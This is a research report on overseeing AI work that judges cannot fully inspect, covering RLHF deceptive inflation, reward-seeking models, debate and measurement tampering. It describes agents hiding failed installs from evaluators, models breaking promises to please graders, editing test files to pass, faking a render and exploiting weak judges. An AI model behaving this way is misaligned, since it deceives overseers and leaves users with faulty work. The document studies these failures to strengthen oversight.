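π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J than π_true, so J_obs − J is larger for π_obs. Because that difference equals E⁺ − E⁻, either E⁺ must have risen or E⁻ must have fallen. A rise in E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) restates the result for AI agents, stating that a worse policy can look optimal only if the evaluation error shifts in its favor by at least as much as the true value it loses.

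This last step does not depend on where the apparent values come from, so it would work equally well for an AI judge that scores renders, as long as the judge's scores and the true values are on the same scale.

### An installation that fails quietly

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads the log. The agent earns 1 point for installing the graphics drivers. It can then try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the graphics card, gaining 10 points if the installation succeeds and losing 5 if it fails. It can also suppress error messages. In the version below, it loses 6 points for a hidden failure because the evaluator dislikes hidden errors.

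If the log shows that the drivers installed but doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have stopped there or hidden a failed CUDA installation. The table gives the true and apparent value of each policy in two cases. In case 1, CUDA installs successfully 50% of the time, and the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent hid a failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA. In case 2, these figures are 10% and 90%.

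| Policy | True value, case 1 | Apparent value, case 1 | True value, case 2 | Apparent value, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In case 1, the best policy is to try CUDA and show any errors, but RLHF selects the policy that hides them. A visible failure is worth −4 points in total. A silent log appears to be worth −2, halfway between the 1 point for stopping and the −5 for a hidden failure. Hiding the error therefore appears to gain 2 points whenever the installation fails. The average overestimate rises from 0 to 1.5, which is deceptive inflation.

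A more suspicious evaluator would remove this incentive. The agent no longer gains by hiding errors once the evaluator thinks a silent log has more than a 5/6 chance (83%) of concealing a failure. But that suspicion can also lead to a worse policy, as in case 2. There, the CUDA installation will probably fail, so the best policy is to stop after installing the drivers. The evaluator distrusts the silent log this leaves, so RLHF selects a policy that visibly attempts CUDA anyway. The agent gives up 3.5 points of true value to avoid looking dishonest, which is called overjustification.

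In a second example, another package by default shows no message when it installs successfully. If the installation works half the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means success, RLHF selects an agent that never tries to install it.

Lang and colleagues also trained policies in these tiny environments with a simulated evaluator. In the CUDA example, the learned policy switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the formula predicted.

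### What the evaluator would have to know

The theorem concerns fully optimal policies. Real training stops short of the optimum, so a generator may never find the trick that would score highest. The theorem also applies only where the policy that looks best to the judge is not the best one, and it gives no estimate of how large the harm will be.

The theory assumes that the evaluator's belief depends only on the observation and that, apart from some random error, they prefer the run with the higher expected value. Lang and colleagues call this optimistic and expect real people to do at least as badly. The belief also does not depend on the agent's policy. If the evaluator knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it, J_obs would equal J, because they could work out the policy's average performance and give accurate feedback even without seeing anything.

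In practice, that knowledge would go out of date as training changes the policy. If a judge has learned that 30% of a generator's brackets are hollow and training raises the share to 60%, the judge will overestimate every bracket that looks sound. The Remote Labor Index's automated judge had a similar problem without any training against it, because its threshold suited older systems.

A developer could instead correct the training rather than the evaluator. If the training software is given what the evaluator saw and what they believe, it can infer the true values from their choices. Some changes to the true values may leave all of the evaluator's choices the same. Lang and colleagues call these changes the ambiguity, and how far the method works depends on them. If there are none, the feedback determines the true values, G, up to a constant, and small errors in the assumed belief cause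 only small errors in the result.

The CUDA example has such an ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the feedback reveals only an average of the values of these two cases. The training software could wrongly assign an extremely high value to success with errors suppressed, and the agent would again learn to hide failures. In the second example, other logs provide the information needed to recover the true values.

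In four test cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the evaluator's limited view found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case was still ambiguous. They also specified the evaluator's beliefs exactly, which nobody can do for a real person looking at a complicated CAD model.

### Revising on a judge's advice

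A judge can also steer a generator without retraining it, by listing faults for it to fix. Kumar and colleagues tested this on instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as length, format or required keywords. Two small open models wrote 1,080 responses, and each model revised its own after reading a report from a judge that had seen the response but not the instruction. A program, rather than an AI judge, then counted how many of the 1,664 constraints the revised responses met.

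They repeated the test on factual questions with the source material hidden from the judge, and on arithmetic with the problem hidden. The table shows the results after one round of revision.

| Feedback | Instructions (constraints met) | Factual questions (correct) | Arithmetic (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
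| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Correct report from a checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

When models revised their responses to follow instructions better, a report from the judge that had not seen the task was worse than no report. With the report, the models fixed 90 constraints and broke 331. When told only to revise, they fixed 98 and broke 56, because they could still reread the instruction. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331 broken constraints. The models broke the other 146, which the judge hadn't mentioned, while changing something else. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of constraints met fell from 85% to 73%, 71% and then 68% over three rounds of revision.

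A judge that sees nothing of the task is an extreme case. In a more realistic version, the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints, as if a developer had put them in separate instructions, and the share of constraints met still fell by 8 points. When the judge saw a random 63% of the constraints, the models gained 4.2 points, almost as much as the 4.8 they gained when it saw them all.

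The other two tasks give weaker evidence against the uninformed judge. On factual questions, its reports did about as much harm as simply asking for a revision. On arithmetic, simply asking for a revision did far more harm than the reports, and the model spoiled 69 of 265 correct solutions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can check a response against an instruction by rereading it, but has nothing new to consult after finishing a calculation.

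When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash, the main judge, uninformed feedback again lowered all three scores. Informed feedback raised them by 7, 16 and 6 points, much more than Gemini's had. The benefit therefore depended both on the judge's access to the material and on how often its complaints were right.

Here the models damaged good work because they acted on false complaints, whereas in Lang and colleagues' theory the harm comes from models learning to exploit false passes. A judge that passes every bracket with a clean render would not cause this damage, because it would make no complaints. Revision would end at once and leave the hollow brackets as they were.

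### A critic that opens the files

The Remote Labor Index is a more encouraging example. The Center for AI Safety added an AI critic because agents were too optimistic about their own work. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the work with the client's brief before sending the work back for revision. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5.

The Center reports that the loop improved results in practice, and people graded the final work, so the improvement was not only the critic's opinion. But the Center published no comparison with and without the critic, so the size of the gain is unknown. The difference from Kumar and colleagues' results also can't be attributed to file access alone, because the critic also had the brief and the agents were much stronger.

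A critic like this can improve the work while making a similar judge less reliable. Suppose 100 deliverables are faulty, 90 in ways that both the critic and the judge can detect and 10 in ways that neither can. The judge's false-pass rate is 10%. If the critic's advice leads the agent to repair 60 of the 90, 40 faulty deliverables remain, including the 10 whose faults the judge cannot detect, so its false-pass rate rises to 25%. This may partly explain why the Index's automated judge overrated the newer models. The critic also failed to prevent GPT-5.5's faked bathroom render.

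### Models that learn about their grader

Neither a robot hand nor a revising model needs to know how its evaluator works, but a language model may know a good deal about it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety group Apollo Research, tested whether such knowledge guides behavior. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

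A model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to serve its users behave alike as long as the grader and the users want the same thing. The researchers therefore set the two against each other:

1. They wrote thousands of realistic documents, such as news articles and training manuals, that describe what the grader rewards and what users or OpenAI's leaders prefer.
2. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which, for example, the grader wants single quotation marks in code and users want double ones. They trained a second copy on the reverse.
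3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and measured how far each copy's style followed the grader.

They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. The results changed much less when the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leaders, with no grader involved, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to every authority.

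A further test, of honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then gave it a coding task it could complete only by breaking the promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when they said the reverse. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

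Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another safety group, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that passed coding tests by editing the test files. On one measure of coding style, this version shifted 86 percentage points toward the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the original. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the same kind of training increased the shift only from 2 points to 15.

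These results matter for judges with limited access because a reward-seeking model could work out what the grader does not check from the grader's description or code, without trial and error. In some tests, the o3 versions searched for or read the grader in up to a third of runs.

But Højmark and colleagues did not test work that a grader cannot open. Anyone who reads the code can see the quotation marks, and the documents described what the grader favoured rather than what was hidden from it. They argue that a reward-seeking model with a flawed grader will pursue what looks correct over what is correct, but they cite earlier work for this and do not measure it. Their evidence of growth during training comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. To extend the method to CAD, researchers could teach one copy of a model that its grader measures the solid and another that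 its grader sees only a render, then compare the two copies' designs on the dimensions that the render hides.

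## What does this mean for overseeing systems that can make what we cannot inspect?

Scalable oversight is the search for ways people or weaker AI systems can supervise AI systems whose work they could not check unaided. Most proposals assume that checking work is easier than doing it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) calls this assumption fundamental to using less capable models to supervise stronger ones. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a couple of minutes. Similarly, designing a flange takes skill, but measuring its circle of bolt holes takes seconds if the checker has the solid model and software that can measure it.

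Someone checking a sudoku can see the whole grid, knows what the digits mean, and is looking at the solution itself rather than someone's description of it. Checking an artifact depends on three corresponding premises: access (the checker can reach the evidence), interpretation (the checker can work out what the evidence means) and faithfulness (the evidence comes from the artifact and shows its real state).

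Access fails when the judge lacks the file or the software to open it, as with the hollow brackets shown only in renders or the shouted bedtime story provided only as a transcript. Interpretation fails when the judge misreads or ignores evidence it has, as with the dnsmasq backdoor. Faithfulness failed with the bathroom picture, and it is in doubt whenever a judge relies on an agent's own claim that it finished the job.

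Sending the judge more of the file helps with access, and a stronger judge helps with interpretation. Neither helps much against a forged picture unless the judge can compare the picture with the model it is supposed to show.

### Debate about a story the judge cannot read

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. The hope is that exposing a lie is easier than defending it, so a judge who could not answer alone can still recognize the better case. Khan and colleagues tested this on questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not:

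1. The researchers gave each debater one of two answers to defend, the correct one or a tempting wrong one.
2. The debaters, both copies of GPT-4 Turbo in the main test, argued for three rounds of at most 150 words each.
3. They could quote the story. Software compared each quotation with the text and marked exact matches as verified, and the judge's instructions were to trust only those.
4. The judge read the arguments and chose an answer.

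For comparison, the researchers ran "consultancy", in which one model argues for a single answer and the judge can question the model. The answer is wrong half the time. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A language model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between that score and the score of a model judge with no help.

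Much of the model judge's accuracy came from the verified quotations. When Khan and colleagues removed them and left only the arguments, the judge became less accurate, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judge was more accurate with the quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments, so the arguments, on balance, helped whichever side was wrong. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a debater could invent a different story in which its answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to find out.

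The researchers also selected for persuasiveness by generating many drafts of an argument and keeping the most convincing. Judges became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. Training similarly pushes a generator toward whatever convinces its judge, and an opponent that can quote the same text provides some protection against this.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on nine sets of questions. On the three sets where the judge could not see the source article, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than when answering without help. But all the judges did best when they were given the article. On mathematics, logic and science questions, where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate helped little or not at all compared with letting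 the judge answer alone. It also made no significant difference on college-level questions with images, which the judge could see.

On the logic questions, the researchers read 12 debates that their strongest judge got wrong and traced 11 of the mistakes to the judge's own logical errors. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case, but the judge did not act on it.

These models are now old and their accuracies are of historical interest, but the finding about the article has a practical use. A developer who can give the judge the CAD file and a way to measure it should do that before setting up a debate about the file.

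### Judges that cannot see the picture

*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) tested a setup closer to a modality gap. Two models that could see an image debated a question about it before a judge that could only read text. Each debater defended the answer it believed, so they debated only when they disagreed. The judge read their arguments and each debater's description of the image. It had no verified quotations, and checked whether each debater's claims were relevant, plausible and consistent with its own description.

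The strongest of the four debaters, Qwen2.5-VL, was right on 55.0% of the questions it disputed with another model. After debate, the judge was right on 60.5% of them, somewhat better than if it had always trusted Qwen. The opponent added little, since the judge reached 59.9% in consultancy with Qwen alone. The gain was much larger for the weakest debater, which was right on 30.7% of its disputed questions, compared with 59.3% for the judge after debate. But much of that gain must have come from opponents that were right more often.

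A judge that cannot see the work can catch a debater that contradicts itself, but not a false account that is consistent. Adhikari and Lapata warn that an eloquent model could mislead such a judge with invented descriptions. Debate also doesn't expose mistakes that both debaters share. If two models look at the same render of a plate and both miss the blocked holes, neither will mention them to the judge.

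Most of the 2026 experiments give the judge all the material and test whether argument helps it interpret that material. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming and logic problems, a second copy criticize the solution, and a weaker model judge it. In three of five pairings, the critic cut the judge's false-pass rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarize its objections without testing them. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added no measurable improvement.

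A judge that cannot open the file would probably do worse, because it cannot test the critic's objections. If a critic reports that a hole is blocked and the generator denies it, a judge with only a render has to choose between the two claims without checking the hole in the file.

People may use arguments better than weaker models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose little-known scientific and technological topics and arranged for about half of their judges to start with a mistaken view. Hearing from a single consultant did not help people, but reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, still only modestly above the 50% that guessing would give. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, and most others gained little.

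The most direct test of debate in training comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a model learned to solve mathematics problems while a weaker model judged its answers and supplied the rewards. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its rewards kept rising. When a critic was trained alongside the solver, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

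The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long texts. In early runs, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated faults. The judge could read every solution, so the experiment does not show whether a critic would protect a judge that cannot inspect the work.

### What could take the place of a quotation?

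A verified quotation is short, software can confirm that it comes from the source, and the judge can read it. Khan and colleagues expect other fields to need other forms of evidence, such as simulations or experimental data. For the artifacts in this report, the nearest counterparts might be these:

| Artifact | Counterpart of a quotation | How software can confirm it | What the judge must still decide |
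|---|---|---|---|
| CAD model | The depth of a named hole | Measure that hole in the delivered file | Whether the depth meets the requirement |
| CAD model | A cross-section at a stated position | Cut the delivered solid there and render it again | Whether the section shows a fault |
| Recording | A clip with start and end times | Cut the same seconds from the delivered file | Whether the voice sounds calm |
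| Program | An input that makes it fail | Run the delivered program on that input | Whether the output is really wrong |

In a debate about the plate whose holes don't go all the way through, the hole depth would be almost as good as a quotation. The critic could cite a depth of 9 mm in a plate 10 mm thick, software could confirm it, and a text-only judge could reach the right verdict.

A clip from a recording works less well because a judge that cannot hear tone of voice gains nothing from it, even if software can prove the clip is genuine. The debaters could cite pitch, loudness or pause length, which software can measure, but none of these settles whether a reading is warm or mocking. The judge has to be able to listen for that, and the tests with identical words in two voices suggest that many audio judges still listen poorly.

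A critic looking for faults in a program can offer much shorter evidence than a generator trying to show that the program is sound. The critic can prove a fault with one failing input, which may fit on a single line, but the generator can't prove that there is no backdoor, however many successful runs it lists.

### Asking the generator for evidence

A developer could require the generator to supply evidence with every artifact, such as measurements and wall cross-sections for a CAD model, tests for a program, or a mathematical proof. The generator knows how it built the artifact, so it may be able to produce this evidence with little extra work. Training can encourage it to do so. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites earlier work in which training a model to convince a small verifier also made its solutions easier for people with limited time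 to check.

A formal proof is the strongest evidence of this kind because a small program called a proof assistant can check every step, so nobody has to trust the generator. But the proof establishes only the formal statement, which Zhang and colleagues note may not match the original informal claim. For example, a proof that a plate has four cylindrical holes 6 mm wide does not show that the holes go all the way through, as a customer's bolts may require.

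Judges could follow a similar rule. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of a source text and made the judge cite one for each complaint, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. But the judge needs the right evidence. In another of their tests, giving it a plausible but wrong document raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9.

The main objection to evidence from the generator is that the generator then chooses what the judge sees. For the plate with blocked holes, it could submit only the overall size, the number of holes and their diameters. Every measurement would be genuine and match the specification, so the judge would pass a useless part.

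Consultancy has the same weakness. In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges who consulted a single model most often went wrong because they failed to get the key quotations out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. In a 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues also let consultants choose which answer to defend. Judges were about as convinced by consultants that chose wrongly as by those that chose correctly.

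Debate deals with this by letting an opponent pick some of the evidence, while Zhang and colleagues let the person checking the work pick it. In their scheme, the AI system makes a claim, the person requests and checks specific details, and acceptance depends only on the checks that pass. If some checks are random, the AI system cannot prepare for just the ones it expects. If a claim covers J requirements and at least one is broken, checking one requirement at random exposes the problem with a probability of at least 1/J, whatever the AI system argues.

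Suppose a part has 20 specified dimensions and one is wrong. If the generator chooses which ten to report, it can always leave out the wrong one. A checker that picks ten at random will find the error half the time. If software can measure all 20, there is no reason to sample, so random checks are most useful when each one takes a person's time.

Each extra check adds another chance of rejecting good work by mistake. If a person misreads 2% of good measurements as faulty, requiring a part to pass 20 checks would reject about a third of perfect parts. Zhang and colleagues work out when a series of small checks can keep the rates of accepting bad work and rejecting good work below chosen limits. Their theorems require a known lower bound on each check's chance of exposing a false claim. Their simulations, which used a second AI model in place of a person, had mixed results.

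Random checks can also find some faults that nobody listed. A program could pick 100 random points where the plate should be solid and test whether each one is metal. The sealed cavity described earlier takes up about 1.4% of that space, so the program would find it about 75% of the time. The program would need an exact description of the intended shape, which doesn't exist for a request such as "a comfortable chair", and the file must not change during the test.

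### When the instruments mislead

All of these methods assume that the measuring software works correctly. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, described a harder case in its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In the main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. If someone puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens and takes the real one, the video looks unchanged. The AI system may have detected that the diamond is gone, and the problem is how to get it to report this "latent" knowledge.

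Suppose an AI system guards a vault that people watch through a camera. Training it to answer questions truthfully may not be enough, because developers can supply correct answers only when they know what happened. The system could match all those answers by reporting what it has worked out about the vault or by predicting what a person watching the camera would believe. The two strategies give different answers only when the camera is wrong and people do not know it, and nobody can supply the correct answer in those cases.

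Deceptive inflation, such as the robot hand in front of the camera, requires only that the evaluator have a limited view. In measurement tampering, the AI system goes further and interferes with the measurements themselves. A coding agent that works on the same machine as its tests could edit the test files, as Redwood Research's version of gpt-oss-120b learned to do. Adding more tests does not help if the agent can edit those too.

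*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Redwood Research, 2023) introduces four text-based datasets for studying this problem. Each example comes with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. When all the measurements are positive, a detector has to decide whether the outcome really occurred or the measurements were tampered with. The paper's techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but were well short of perfect. The models were small by current standards, and none of the datasets involved CAD files or recordings.

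A developer can protect the measurement of a finished file from tampering by copying the file to a separate machine and measuring it with software that the generator never had access to. The judge for Google DeepMind's office tasks already works in a fresh container. Measuring a CAD solid or a recording does not change it, and several independent programs can measure the same copy. Software is harder to test reliably, because a program can try to detect that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends. An agent's changes to a live system are harder still to check, since the agent may have altered the records that a judge would later inspect.

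### Will the gap close by itself?

There are good reasons to expect AI judges to catch up. The Center for AI Safety attributed its automated judge's failure to poor software skills, and AI developers are working hard to improve those skills because customers want agents that can use professional applications. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues wrote that automated grading of the Remote Labor Index was not feasible. They also found that many of the agents' failures occurred because the agents could not check their own work, especially in architecture, game development and web development. An agent that learns to open its own 3D model and notice a malformed bathtub can use the same skill to judge another agent's model. Measuring a hole in a part should also be easier to learn than designing the part.

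The opposing argument is that generators gain the same skills and use them to make work whose faults are harder to find. According to Elasky and colleagues, Saunders and others found in 2022 that larger models were better critics but also produced work that was harder to criticize. Engels and others found in 2025 that, under every method they tested, oversight succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. The Index's judge, which passed bad work more often when it came from newer generators, may be an example. A developer could upgrade the judge too, but Kenton and colleagues, writing in 2026, regard using each generation of models to grade the next as a natural way for AI development to proceed, and the judge would then always be one generation behind.

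A different objection concerns access, which depends more on the developer than on the model. Better software skills cannot help a judge that receives only a render. Kumar and colleagues point out that what a judge sees depends on who built the check, and that standard templates have no place for much of what the generator worked from, such as its instructions and tools.

The lack of suitable tools seems the problem most likely to ease without special effort, starting with formats that free software can open. Google DeepMind's judge already comes close to experts on office files when it has a detailed list of criteria. Access to the file will improve only where developers provide it, and the evidence will be faithful only if they keep the generator from accessing the tools that produce it. It is hardest to predict whether judges will learn to find faults faster than generators learn to avoid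 the obvious ones.

### The price of asking an expert

Human graders can fill some of the gap in the meantime, but they take time and money. In *GDPval*, an expert took 109 minutes on average to review a piece of work, at a cost of $86. That is more than a quarter of the time needed to do the task from scratch, which took 404 minutes and cost $361.

The Remote Labor Index took much less time to grade. Three graders spent 11.4 minutes each, about 34 minutes in total, on a project that had taken a professional 28.9 hours on average, or about 2% of the professional's time. Their instructions set a limit of 20 minutes, and most of the work was easy to reject. *GDPval*'s experts had to compare good pieces of work and justify their choice in detail, so their 109 minutes is probably a better guide to how long checking capable systems will take.

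OpenAI also estimated when it pays to let an AI system try a task first. An expert reviews the result and does the task from scratch if the result is not good enough. If M is the time the AI system takes, R the review time, H the time the expert needs to do the task, and w the share of results that are good enough, then

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)·H.

M is only a few minutes, so the arrangement saves time when w is greater than R/H, which is 27% for *GDPval*'s averages. GPT-4o, with a w of 12.5%, would have made experts slower, while GPT-5, with a w of 39%, would have made them about 1.12 times as fast. If an expert spent 109 minutes reviewing each result, even a system whose work was always good enough could make experts at most 3.7 times as fast. The estimate also assumes that the review never misses a serious mistake.

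Training needs far more grades than this. At *GDPval*'s pace, having experts grade 100,000 attempts would take about 180,000 hours and cost $8.6 million. Experts can save time by writing criteria for an AI judge instead. The experts behind Google DeepMind's benchmark spent longer preparing each task than a single review takes, but the judge can apply their criteria to every later attempt at that task.
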